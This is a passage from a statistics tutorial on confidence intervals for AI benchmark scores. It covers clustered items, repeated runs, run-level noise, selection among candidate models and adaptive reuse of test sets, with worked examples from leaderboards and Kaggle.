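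For each of the 40 authors, the cluster total is the number of items classified correctly minus 9, and the squares of these totals add up to 66. The clustered standard error is √66/400 = 0.0203, or 2.03 percentage points, compared with 1.50 for independent trials. The formula needs no assumption about cluster sizes or about equal correlation in every cluster, and it works for partial credit.

| Method for the 40 authors | 95% interval | Above 86%? |
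|---|---|---|
| Wilson, 400 independent trials | 86.7% to 92.6% | Yes |
| Clustered standard error × 1.96 | 86.02% to 93.98% | Barely |
| Clustered standard error, corrected for 40 clusters | 85.8% to 94.2% | No |
| Wilson, effective sample size only | 85.2% to 93.4% | No |
| Wilson, effective sample size and degrees of freedom | 85.0% to 93.4% | No |

The second row is the usual clustered interval. It is still a Wald interval, so it has the usual faults near 100%, and it tends to be too narrow when there are few clusters. This is because the formula measures how far the clusters are from the sample's own average, which they are closer to overall than to the true accuracy, and because it estimates the variance from only one number per cluster. The third row widens the interval by multiplying the variance by G/(G − 1) and using the t-distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom.

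*When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?* (MacKinnon, 2026) reviews this problem for economics, where clustered standard errors are routine. Their reliability depends on the number of clusters rather than the number of observations. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 clusters from the economists Colin Cameron and Douglas Miller, and an econometrics textbook suggests 42. MacKinnon calls such a cutoff a severe over-simplification, because clusters that differ greatly also make the results unreliable. If 19 clusters have 500 observations each, adding a twentieth with only 10 does little harm, but if the twentieth has 10,000, no method is trustworthy because that cluster contains more than half the data.

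MacKinnon recommends the cluster jackknife over the usual formula. The tester recomputes the accuracy with each cluster left out in turn and bases the standard error on how much the accuracy changes. For a plain average over clusters of equal size, this gives exactly the corrected standard error in the third row. With unequal clusters it gives a larger one, because leaving out a big cluster changes the average more. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2024), in *Cluster-Robust Jackknife and Bootstrap Inference*, also propose the jackknife for logistic regression, which models right-or-wrong outcomes, because the usual clustered formula can be very unreliable there.

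The simple formula works well when there are many clusters. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports simulations with 10,000 observations and at least 100 clusters, in which intervals with a clustered variance had the intended 95% coverage and intervals that ignored the clusters had lower coverage.

### Resampling whole clusters

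The cluster bootstrap resamples clusters with replacement and keeps every item in each, whereas the ordinary bootstrap resamples single items. It also works for F1, and the Python library *evalci* (2026) provides it. *CocoonBench* (2026), a test of multilingual search agents, has 200 tasks, each with three versions of the prompt, and its intervals come from resampling the tasks.

*Beyond Detection* (Xu, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) used the method on 300 conversations about renting a home, some legitimate and some scams, built from 20 scenarios. GPT-4o raised a false alarm in 12 of 60 legitimate cases (20%). Resampling the 20 scenarios gave an interval of 5% to 40% for the false-alarm rate, wider than the Wilson interval of 12% to 32% that treats the 60 cases as independent.

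Another result in the same table shows a weakness of both the cluster bootstrap and the ordinary one. The model Qwen2.5-7B intervened in none of the 240 scam cases, and its interval runs from 0% to 0%. Counting scenarios instead of cases gives a valid upper limit. If the 20 scenarios are a random sample, then with 95% confidence the model would intervene at least once in at most 13.9% of all such scenarios, so its overall intervention rate is also at most 13.9%. Treating the 240 cases as independent would have given a limit of 1.2%. The same reasoning applies to a classifier that makes no errors. With clusters of equal size, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its error rate at 3 divided by the number of clusters.

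The hierarchical bootstrap resamples the clusters and then also resamples the items within each one. This counts the variation within clusters twice, because each cluster's observed score already includes it. With an ICC of 0.1, the second resampling inflates the variance estimate by about 50% for clusters of three items and by about 22% for clusters of 30.

Anglin compared all these methods in a simulation of 2,000 people with 60 texts each. Every person had their own success probability, with an average of 90% and a standard deviation of 10 points, which makes the ICC about 0.1. Each test sampled between 5 and 50 people, with about 3 or about 30 texts per person, and Anglin repeated it 1,000 times for each number of people. With 30 texts per person, nominal 95% Agresti-Coull intervals that ignored the clustering covered the true accuracy only about 65% of the time. At 20 people, the other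 methods did much better:

| Method (20 people, about 30 texts each) | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Agresti-Coull, effective sample size only | 93.0% |
| Agresti-Coull, effective sample size and degrees of freedom | 94.7% |
| Cluster bootstrap with an imaginary person added | 91.7% |
| Hierarchical bootstrap with an imaginary person added | 94.7% |

The cluster bootstrap can include an imaginary person with one right and one wrong answer, like the imaginary trials in the ordinary bootstrap. Without this addition, its coverage was below 90% when the data came from fewer than 20 people. Wald intervals were still too narrow after adjustment for the intraclass correlation (ICC).

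With only three texts per person, the hierarchical bootstrap gave wider intervals than necessary, and the cluster bootstrap with the imaginary person had close to 95% coverage. Anglin therefore recommends the cluster bootstrap for very small clusters and the adjusted Wilson or Agresti-Coull interval for larger ones, with the hierarchical bootstrap for F1. The simulation covered only one average accuracy and one ICC, so the methods could rank differently for a classifier with 99% accuracy or a set of template variants with an ICC of 0.8.

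### The beta-binomial model

The methods so far correct the variance but still approximate the rest of the distribution. The beta-binomial model specifies the full distribution of the number of right answers in each cluster. Each cluster has its own success probability, which follows a beta distribution with mean p, and the number of right answers in the cluster is binomial with that probability. If the two parameters of the beta distribution sum to d, the ICC is 1/(d + 1), so an ICC of 0.1 means d = 9.

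For a classifier with 90% accuracy and an ICC of 0.1, the model predicts that about 19 of 40 authors get all ten items right and about 5 get seven or fewer right. In the example, 21 authors got all ten right and 5 got seven or fewer, while the binomial prediction was 14 and 3.

Bowyer and colleagues used this model to test methods for clustered data. In each simulation they drew an overall accuracy and a value of d at random, then a success probability for each cluster, then the answers. On small tests, both ordinary and clustered normal intervals fell short of their nominal coverage. Only a Bayesian interval based on the beta-binomial model reached nominal coverage at every sample size.

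They compute that interval by importance sampling:

1. Draw thousands of pairs of p and d from the prior.
2. Give each pair a weight equal to the beta-binomial probability of the observed cluster scores.
3. Redraw the values of p in proportion to the weights and take the middle 95%.

As in their simulation of independent trials, the true values came from the Bayesian method's own prior, which favors that method. The prior also matters on real data. Bowyer and colleagues give d an exponential distribution with mean 1, which puts half the probability on an ICC above 0.59 and about 1 in 8,000 on an ICC below 0.1. That may suit template variants. For messages grouped by author, it would pull the estimated ICC upwards and make the interval too wide, so a tester should choose a prior that gives small ICCs a reasonable probability.

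They also wrote that they knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method for small clustered tests. Anglin's later simulations suggest that the adjusted Wilson and Agresti-Coull intervals work for such tests when the ICC is moderate.

### Very few clusters, one cluster or unknown clusters

Qiu measured what happens as a test of fixed size draws on fewer sources. The data were GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated from templates, and the answers of a small mathematics model. The ICC was 0.74. Each test had 100 problems, and Qiu drew 1,000 tests of each kind:

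| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, ordinary interval | Coverage, cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary intervals were about 13.5 points wide in every row, but the scores varied more than three times as much in the last row as in the first.

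Economists use the wild cluster bootstrap when there are very few clusters. It keeps every cluster, flips the sign of each cluster's total difference from the average at random, and compares the observed result with the results of many such flips. *The Wild Bootstrap with a Small Number of Large Clusters* refers to simulations in which the method worked well with as few as five clusters, and gives conditions under which a version of it is valid when the clusters are few but large. With five clusters, there are only 32 combinations of signs, so the observed result can be compared with few others.

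No calculation on test data from a single cluster can estimate how much accuracy varies between clusters. The items' differences from the average add up to zero, so the clustered standard error is zero, and a cluster bootstrap draws the same cluster every time. Qiu also used SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software-repair tasks from 12 code repositories. When all 40 tasks in a test came from one repository, the cluster bootstrap's intervals never contained the score on all 500 tasks.

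The missing information has to come from other data, so Qiu used such data to estimate the ICC, then multiplied the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. For GSM-Symbolic, 15 other source questions gave an ICC of 0.74, which makes intervals for ten variants per template 2.77 times as wide. Coverage for the 10 × 10 tests rose to 93%. For SWE-bench, estimating the ICC from the public results of ten earlier systems gave coverage of 94% to 95%, even with a single repository.

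A borrowed ICC describes a typical system, and the system under test may differ. On SWE-bench, the middle 90% of systems had ICCs between 0.007 and 0.073. The correction also failed for a different metric, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is right. With ten templates, coverage for that metric was only 76%. If no suitable ICC exists, the tester can limit the claim to the one cluster tested, for example by reporting accuracy only for messages by a particular author.

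A tester who suspects clusters but can't identify them can still calculate the design effect at which the claim would fail, which is about 1.3 for the 40 authors and the 86% requirement. If a plausible guess at the size and similarity of the groups gives a higher design effect, the data don't support the claim.

### Keeping clusters out of the training data

The same groups cause a different error if some of their members are in the training data. A classifier trained on half of an author's messages can learn that person's habits, do well on the other half, and then do worse on strangers. Its test score is too high, and no confidence interval corrects this, because an interval covers only random variation around the expected score, not bias in the expected score itself. Anglin advises splitting at the highest level of the data, so that all texts by one person are on the same side of the split.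 The exception is a classifier that will only be used on the same people, since what it learned about them will still apply.

It is easy to group items at the wrong level. Qiu first split the GSM-Symbolic templates into one set for estimating the ICC and another for checking the prediction, separately for each difficulty version. But all three versions came from the same 100 original questions. Of the roughly 35 original questions in the first set, 28 to 37 also appeared in the second, depending on the split. Splitting by original question instead did not change the results for ordinary accuracy, but it lowered the coverage for the 16-attempt metric from 80% to 76% with ten templates. Some of that drop may come from having fewer distinct questions for estimating the ICC.

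## Several runs on the same items

A language model that picks its words partly at random may get an item right on one run and wrong on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation in AI agents that repair software. They ran three models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times in each of twelve setups. Within a setup, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A published gain of two or three points, based on one run of each system, may therefore be due to chance.

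Repeated runs also measure how consistently an agent solves the same tasks, which a single run can't. One of the agents solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. The 52.9% matters to a user who can check the result and retry, and the 15.5% to a user who can't.

Running 100 items ten times each gives 1,000 scored trials, but they are not independent because the ten runs on each item form a cluster. A binomial formula therefore does not apply to the total.

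### Two sources of variance

Each item i has its own success probability p_i, with mean p over the population of items. Two quantities describe how a score varies:

- σ_b², the variance between items, is the variance of the p_i around p.
- μ_w, the average variance within an item, is the mean of p_i(1 − p_i), the variance of one run once the item is fixed.

Together they make up the full variance of a single trial, p(1 − p). Averaging R independent runs on an item divides the second part by R. It leaves the first part alone, because a hard item stays hard however often the model tries it. The average score on a randomly drawn item therefore has variance σ_b² + μ_w/R, and averaging over N such items gives

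variance of the observed accuracy = (σ_b² + μ_w/R)/N

This is the variance for generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy the items are fixed, so σ_b² drops out and the variance is μ_w/(RN). Pooling all the runs into one binomial count gives (σ_b² + μ_w)/(RN), which is wrong for both targets. For generalized accuracy, it divides σ_b² by R, although more runs can't reduce the variance between items. For benchmark accuracy, it shouldn't include σ_b² at all.

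### An example with 850 right out of 1,000

Suppose a model answers 100 items ten times each, gets 850 of the 1,000 answers right, and has these scores on the separate items:

| Right out of ten | Items |
|---|---|
| 10 | 76 |
| 9 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 0 | 6 |

The tester can estimate both variances in three steps:

1. For each item, multiply the share of right answers by the share of wrong ones, and average over the items. This gives 0.0354. Multiply by R/(R − 1) = 10/9, because a few runs understate the variance within an item. The result, 0.0393, estimates μ_w.
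2. Compute the variance of the 100 item averages, which is 0.0930. It estimates σ_b² + μ_w/R.
3. Subtract 0.0393/10 from 0.0930 to get σ_b² = 0.0891. The ICC is 0.0891/(0.0891 + 0.0393), or about 0.7.

| Calculation | Variance formula | 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, as 1,000 independent trials | (σ_b² + μ_w)/(RN) | 2.2 points |
| Generalized accuracy | (σ_b² + μ_w/R)/N | 6.0 points |
| Benchmark accuracy | μ_w/(RN) | 1.2 points |

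The pooled figure would be right for 1,000 different items with one run each. For generalized accuracy, these 1,000 runs give only as much precision as about 137 such items.

The interval for generalized accuracy needs only the second step. The tester treats the 100 item averages as the data and divides their variance by 100. In *scBench*, a test of AI agents on cell-biology data, Workman, Yang and colleagues (2026) average in two stages and then use the t-distribution. The best model they tested got 52.8% over three runs of 394 problems, with a 95% interval of 48.3% to 57.2%. Pooling the 1,182 runs would have given a half-width of 2.8 points instead of about 4.5. On their earlier *SpatialBench* (2025), which has 146 problems, the top model's interval is also about 1.6 times as wide as a pooled one. Both ratios imply an ICC of about 0.7.

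All these intervals are approximate. As with the 40 authors, using one trial per cluster gives a guaranteed lower bound on generalized accuracy. If a run chosen in advance gets 85 of the 100 items right, the exact 95% lower bound is about 78%. For benchmark accuracy, the exact bound on the pooled count is valid but looser than necessary.

### Pooled intervals on real leaderboards

The pooled intervals that Zhou and colleagues computed for 99 programming problems were too narrow for generalized accuracy (on new problems) and too wide for benchmark accuracy (on the fixed set). GPT-4.1's pooled 95% interval was 8.6 points wide, but the correct width was 18.2 points for generalized accuracy and 4.1 for benchmark accuracy. When they simulated data resembling three of the models, the pooled intervals covered generalized accuracy only 60% to 72% of the time and benchmark accuracy at least 99.6%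 of the time.

Zhou and colleagues found 12 neighboring pairs of models on their leaderboard that were too close to separate, including the pairs within the top three. When they resampled the problems, the leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, came first only 57% of the time.

The LessWrong post *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill* reports a similar result for Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which agents attempt 89 command-line tasks at least five times each. The ICC was between 0.5 and 0.8, pooled intervals were about half as wide as they should have been, and 24 of 25 neighboring pairs on the leaderboard were too close to separate.

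The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard lists the top agent at 83.4% ± 2.2 after five attempts at each of 89 tasks. Even if all 445 attempts were independent, the 95% margin would be 3.5 points. The published margin is therefore too small to be a 95% margin for accuracy on new tasks, though it could be one for accuracy on these 89 tasks.

### How much repetition can gain

For generalized accuracy, even unlimited runs leave a variance of σ_b²/N. The half-widths for the 100 items in the example show how quickly the gain runs out:

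| Runs per item | Generalized accuracy | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 points | 3.9 points |
| 2 | 6.5 points | 2.7 points |
| 5 | 6.1 points | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 6.0 points | 1.2 points |
| Unlimited | 5.9 points | 0 points |

Miller calculates the gain from repeated runs for a benchmark whose items are spread evenly over all success probabilities from 0 to 1. The variance between items is then 1/12 and the average variance within an item is 1/6. With K runs per item, the variance of the accuracy estimate is (1 + 2/K)/3 of its single-run value. Two runs cut it by a third, four by half and six by five ninths. The reduction can never exceed two thirds, so intervals can become at most 42% narrower.

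Repeated runs may narrow intervals much less on real benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues calculated the ratio of the variance with one run to the variance with unlimited runs, which is 1 + μ_w/σ_b². This ratio would be 3 on Miller's benchmark, but its median on their problems was 1.34, which allows intervals to narrow by at most 14%. Across models, this limit ranged from 2% to 23%. The gain is small because, on most problems, a model succeeded either every time or never, so repetition had little randomness to average out.

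Those figures come from one benchmark at one temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Zhou and colleagues used 0.3 where the provider allowed it, and they note that a higher temperature, or more problems of middling difficulty, would raise the limit. Bjarnason and colleagues' data suggest that it can be considerably higher. One agent at temperature 1.0 averaged 34.4% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. If the runs were independent, about half the variance of a single trial was within tasks, so repetition could narrow an interval by up to roughly 30%.

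If a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single token (a word or piece of a word), the tester can score the item by the probability that the model gives to the correct token. This removes the randomness within items and, as Miller points out, is as precise as unlimited runs. The scores are then fractions, so the tester needs the standard error of their mean instead of a binomial formula.

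### Choosing the number of runs

The best number of runs for generalized accuracy depends on what a new item costs. If c_p is the cost of writing and checking an item and c_g the cost of one run, a budget B pays for N = B/(c_p + R·c_g) items. Substituting this N into the variance formula and minimizing over R gives Zhou and colleagues' rule:

R* = √(μ_w · c_p / (σ_b² · c_g))

In the example, if a new item costs as much as 100 runs, R* is 6.6, so the tester should run each item about seven times. If new items cost nothing, as when the tester samples from a large archive, one run per item is best. On Zhou and colleagues' problems, repeated runs become worthwhile when a problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run, and five runs per problem are best when it costs about 88 times as much.

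The exact number of runs matters little. If problems cost ten times as much as the tester assumed, five runs make the interval only 1.3% wider than the best design would. If problems cost a tenth as much as assumed, the interval is 9% wider. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main reason to repeat runs on their benchmark is to estimate σ_b² and μ_w separately. They recommend doing a pilot with two or three runs, then spending the rest of the budget on new problems.

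For benchmark accuracy the items can't be increased, so only more runs help. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, cites Bjarnason and colleagues' calculation that detecting a two-point gain takes about 9 runs and a one-point gain about 36. The usual formula for the number of runs of each agent gives the same answers:

runs = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · s²/δ²

Here s is the standard deviation of the run scores, taken as 1.5 points, and δ is the gain to detect. The formula assumes a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. A gain found this way holds for those 500 tasks and may not carry over to others.

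### Why lowering the temperature doesn't help

At temperature 0 a model should always choose its most probable next token, so the variation between runs should disappear. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise.

First, setting the temperature to 0 can move noise from within items to between them. Suppose a model's success probabilities on a set of true-or-false questions are spread evenly from 0 to 1 at temperature 1. At temperature 0, the model always gets the questions above 50% right and the ones below 50% wrong. The variance between items triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. A single run is as noisy as before for generalized accuracy, but repeating it no longer reduces the noise.

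Second, changing the temperature can change the score itself. If the success probabilities are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, the accuracy is 66.7% at temperature 1 and 75% at temperature 0. Bjarnason and colleagues saw a change in the other direction with DeepSWE-preview, which solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0 with the same agent software. Devstral-2 scored about the same at both of its temperature settings with that software.

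Their runs at temperature 0 also still varied, with standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 points. Rounding differences in parallel calculations and the way servers group requests can change which token has the highest probability. A tester should therefore use the temperature at which people will use the model, even if that is 0, and measure the remaining noise.

### Noise shared by a whole run

So far the runs on an item have been independent. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists hardware and the test environment among the sources of variation in scores, and these can raise or lower every result in a run together. If such shifts have variance σ_r² from run to run, they add a term to the variance of the score:

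σ_b²/N + μ_w/(RN) + σ_r²/R

The between-run term doesn't shrink as N grows. Suppose a model scores 85% in one run of 10,000 items, which gives a binomial half-width of 0.7 points. If differences in conditions between runs shift accuracy with a standard deviation of 2 points, the real half-width is 4.0 points, and this can't be detected from that run alone.

Several runs can reveal an effect shared by the items in a run. In the example with 100 items, random variation in the answers alone should give the ten run scores a standard deviation of √(0.0393/100), or 2.0 points. A much larger standard deviation points to such an effect. The comparison is rough, because a standard deviation estimated from few runs is uncertain. With eight runs, the uncertainty is about 27%, according to Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*.

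Roig computes intervals directly from the scores of whole runs, usually eight runs of 570 test items, using the t-distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of runs. These intervals include shared noise that changes from run to run. They leave out variation from the choice of the 19 question templates, which are the same in every run, and from any condition that stayed constant. Eight runs on one afternoon don't measure how accuracy would differ on another day or on different machines.

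An AI agent writes and runs programs, so its score depends on the memory, processor time and total time it gets. ZenML's *LLMOps database* describes tests in which Anthropic varied these resources over six settings and found a 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0, larger than the differences between many agents ranked next to each other. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench ran its tasks with generous resources, chose limits that did not affect the scores, and gave every task eight hours. Timeouts and errors became less frequent.

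**Provider changes.** A company can change a model that testers use over the internet. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) runs about 100 everyday tests on many models once a day. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell slightly between two days. Two days later OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after release, though the fall may have been a coincidence. Several models also swapped ranks from day to day in August, but with so few tests, random variation in their answers could explain that too. On 100 items, the example model's score would vary by about 2 points from run to run even if the provider changed nothing. *GardenBench* also cites a study of a larger change, in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June.

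A model might give worse answers at busy times of day if providers save computation under heavy load. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, asked a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours for about three months. They attribute about 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages to daily and weekly rhythms, with a swing of 14 points between the highest and lowest values.

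Their own figures suggest a much smaller effect. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.260 on a scale from 0 to 1, so averages of ten independent answers would have a variance of about 0.0068 even with no rhythm. Their results imply a variance of about 0.0069. They also tested nearly 90 frequencies against a threshold that each would pass by chance 5% of the time. Noise alone would produce about four passes, and six frequencies passed. *Agents of Discovery* (2025), which ran GPT-4.1 on a data-analysis task over five days including a weekend, found faster responses at the weekend but fairly stable average performance.

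Tschisgale and Wulff recommend spacing the runs evenly over a full week. A tester who already plans seven runs can do one a day without adding any, and any shift between days then shows up in the scatter of the run scores.

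## Test data used to choose the classifier or to stop sampling

The bounds so far assume that the tester chose one classifier and one number of trials before seeing any results. Developers often compare several versions on the test items and report the best, or watch the score and stop testing when it is high enough. Either practice invalidates the ordinary bound, but both can be corrected for.

### The best of 20 classifiers

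Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a classifier and scores each on the same 500 items. Every version has a true accuracy of 80%, and their errors are independent. The standard error of each score is 1.79 percentage points. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score will be about 80 + 1.87 × 1.79 = 83.3%, although no version has a true accuracy above 80%.

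Suppose 20 versions of a classifier each have a true accuracy of 80%, and the numbers they get right on 500 test examples are independent. Each version's count is binomial, but the highest of the 20 is not. The highest is at most k only if all 20 counts are, which has probability F(k)^20, where F(k) is the binomial probability that one version gets at most k right. The ordinary 95% lower bound is above 80% when a version gets 416 or more right. This happens 3.95% of the time for a single version, but 1 − 0.9605^20 = 55% of the time for the best of 20.

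Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) state in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that the reported version of the classifier must be independent of the test set. That condition fails here because the developer picked the version for its score on that set.

The simplest fix is a fresh test set. The developer picks the best-scoring version on the first 500 items, runs only that version on 500 new ones, and computes the ordinary bound from the new results. Randomized smoothing likewise takes separate samples to choose a class and to estimate its probability.

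The other repair is to divide α by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, the developer computes each lower bound at a risk of 0.05/20 = 0.25%. The chance that at least one of the 20 bounds is too high is at most 20 × 0.25% = 5%, so all 20 bounds, including the winner's, hold with 95% confidence. This is true however the errors are related, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances.

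| Procedure | Typical result | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bound on the best score (invalid) | 417 of 500 | 80.4% |
| α divided by 20 | 417 of 500 | 78.3% |
| Fresh set of 500 items for the winner | 400 of 500 | 76.8% |
| Choose on 250 items, test on the other 250 | 200 of 250 | 75.4% |

Dividing α by the number of candidates requires no new test items, but the developer has to count every candidate, including those abandoned early. A fresh test set works even if nobody kept count, and the chosen classifier's observed accuracy on it is not inflated by the selection.

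In practice, versions of a classifier usually fail on many of the same items, which reduces the inflation. If the correlation between their scores is r, the average inflation is √(1 − r) times what it would be for independent scores. At a correlation of 0.75, the best of 20 would score about 81.7%, and dividing α by 20 would be more conservative than necessary.

### Why many candidates cost little

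Hoeffding's inequality shows how the cost grows. The chance that at least one of m classifiers scores t or more too high is at most m · e^(−2nt²), which is m times the limit for a single one. Setting this equal to α and solving for n gives

n = ln(m/α) / (2t²)

The required number of test items grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate classifiers. For a margin of 5 percentage points, each tenfold increase in candidates adds about 460 items.

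| Candidates | Risk allowed for each | Lower bound for 417 of 500 | Items for a 5-point Hoeffding margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80.4% | 600 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 78.3% | 1,199 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 76.2% | 1,981 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000005% | 73.2% | 3,363 |

The chance that luck inflates a classifier's test accuracy by more than the margin falls exponentially as the margin widens, so a slightly wider margin can cover many more candidates.

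### When each version depends on the last score

Dividing α assumes that the list of candidates was fixed before anyone saw the test results. In practice, a developer tests one version and uses its score to design the next. Dwork and colleagues call this adaptive analysis and show how misleading the results can be.

One simulation used 10,000 training items and 10,000 test items, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. No classifier can have a true accuracy above 50% on such data. The simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and a magnitude above a small threshold, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the test set. An ordinary 95% lower bound would have been about 62%.

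Although the analyst used the test set only to confirm what the training set suggested, about 500 of the 10,000 meaningless attributes pass both checks by chance. Their average correlation with the test labels is about 0.015, and the classifier adds them up. The sum favors the right label by about 7.6 units on average, with a standard deviation of about 22.4, so the classifier gets the label right 63% of the time.

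One can still bound an adaptive process by counting the versions it could have produced. Suppose the developer submits 100 versions and learns only whether each one passed. The second version depends on one yes-or-no answer, so it is one of two possibilities. The third is one of four, and in total there are fewer than 2^100 possible versions. The developer's habits and the training data determine all of them before the first answer arrives, so dividing α among them is valid. With 10,000 test items, Hoeffding's inequality gives these margins:

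| What the developer learns | Possible versions | Margin at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One version, tested once | 1 | 1.2 points |
| 100 versions listed in advance | 100 | 1.9 points |
| 100 versions, pass or fail, at most five passes | 1.3 billion | 3.5 points |
| 100 versions, pass or fail | about 10^30 | 6.0 points |
| 100 versions, exact scores | about 10^396 | 21 points |

A leaderboard that reveals less therefore allows a tighter guarantee. Dwork and colleagues use this kind of counting in SparseValidate, an algorithm that answers yes-or-no questions about the test set until it has given a fixed number of positive answers.

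Their other algorithm, Thresholdout, keeps the test set behind a program. For each query, such as the accuracy of a new classifier, it works as follows:

1. It compares the average on the training set with the average on the test set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold with some random noise added, it returns the training average, which reveals almost nothing about the test set.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the test average with random noise added and uses up one unit of a fixed budget.
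4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout kept the classifier from fitting the test set. In a second experiment, where 20 attributes predicted the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

However, to guarantee answers within 5 points of the truth at 95% confidence for 100 queries and a budget of ten, the theorem requires about 55 million test items. A separate fresh test set for each of the 100 versions would take only about 166,000 items altogether. Dwork and colleagues ran their experiments with weaker settings than the proof needs, and they say that the values in the proof are not meant for direct use. The method's main advantage is that the number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the test set as long as few of them overfit. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) objects that the number of bad hypotheses the method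 can handle still grows only with the square of the test set's size, and proposes a mechanism for confirming finished hypotheses before publication.

### How much harm reuse has done

The worst case is a poor guide to what usually happens. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), measured the harm in 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle randomly splits each test set into a public part, whose scores competitors see throughout the competition, and a private part, whose scores stay hidden until the end. If competitors fit their classifiers to the public part, the public scores should be higher than the private ones.

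In the four accuracy competitions with the most submissions, public and private scores were nearly equal. Among the top 10% of submissions, the largest deviations were about one percentage point. These occurred in two competitions, and in one of them the private scores were higher. There were traces of overfitting, since the differences were often larger than random splitting would produce. Chance was the least plausible explanation among the top submissions, which competitors had tuned the most. But with test sets this large, even a tiny difference is statistically significant.

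The size of the test sets explains part of the result. The most popular competition had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public test items. If the submissions had been fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality would limit the inflation to 0.5 points for all of them at once, with 95% confidence. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting from reuse, but note that a reliable recommendation needs broader study.

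Five of the 34 accuracy competitions had larger gaps. One had a non-random split, and three had a public or private test set of 90 to 209 items. The fifth had about 4,000 items recorded from only seven people, so its effective sample size was probably far smaller. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that substantial overfitting is unlikely in ordinary machine learning work and question whether limits on test-set reuse make results more reliable. That conclusion is based on large test sets. Many language-model benchmarks have a few hundred items, closer in size to the three small outliers than to the typical competition. Scores can also drop on newly collected items because the items differ, which is a separate problem from overfitting.

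### Hidden attempts and hidden test sets

On Kaggle, every submission goes through the same system, and competitors can't see the scores used for the final ranking until the end. A leaderboard that lets developers discard bad scores lacks both protections. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers and a statistical model turns the votes into a score for each language model. They found that a few companies could test many private variants and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and some had submitted models to it.

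To measure the effect, they entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of roughly 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. Because the copies are identical, keeping the higher score means selecting by luck alone. By the same calculation as for the 20 classifiers, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average.

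When the variants differ in quality, choosing the best one also finds a better model, so the gain in score is not all selection bias. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of another model, which scored 1097 and 1059 with nine models in between, and some of that gap may be real. The gain in their simulation of private testing also combines bias with real improvement, and the paper gives inconsistent figures for it: about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from twenty in another.

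They recommend that the Arena publish every score permanently and limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time. Both measures would help a reader compute a valid bound, because dividing α among the attempts requires knowing how many there were.

Another approach is to keep the test items away from developers. In July 2026, NIST announced the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which runs volunteered models on hidden data. NIST (2026) says in the program's road map that the sealed environment reduces the risk of test items entering the training data. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public-safety video, and NIST warns that results on so few datasets may not predict performance elsewhere.

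Selection can still occur when the test items are hidden. Kaggle hides its test labels, yet competitors can tune to the public scores. PYMNTS reports that AITE will give developers detailed information about their models' performance. If a developer could submit 20 versions against the same hidden items and publicize the best, the example of the 20 classifiers would apply. A hidden test set supports an ordinary binomial bound only for a model's first submission, or when the organizers bring in new items.

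### Cross-validation scores are not independent trials

When labelled data are scarce, developers often use cross-validation instead of a separate test set. They divide the data into, say, ten equal parts called folds, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each fold has been the test fold once. Each item is then scored once, by a classifier that didn't train on it. If 60 of 90 items are classified correctly, putting k = 60 and n = 90 into a binomial formula can give a misleading bound.

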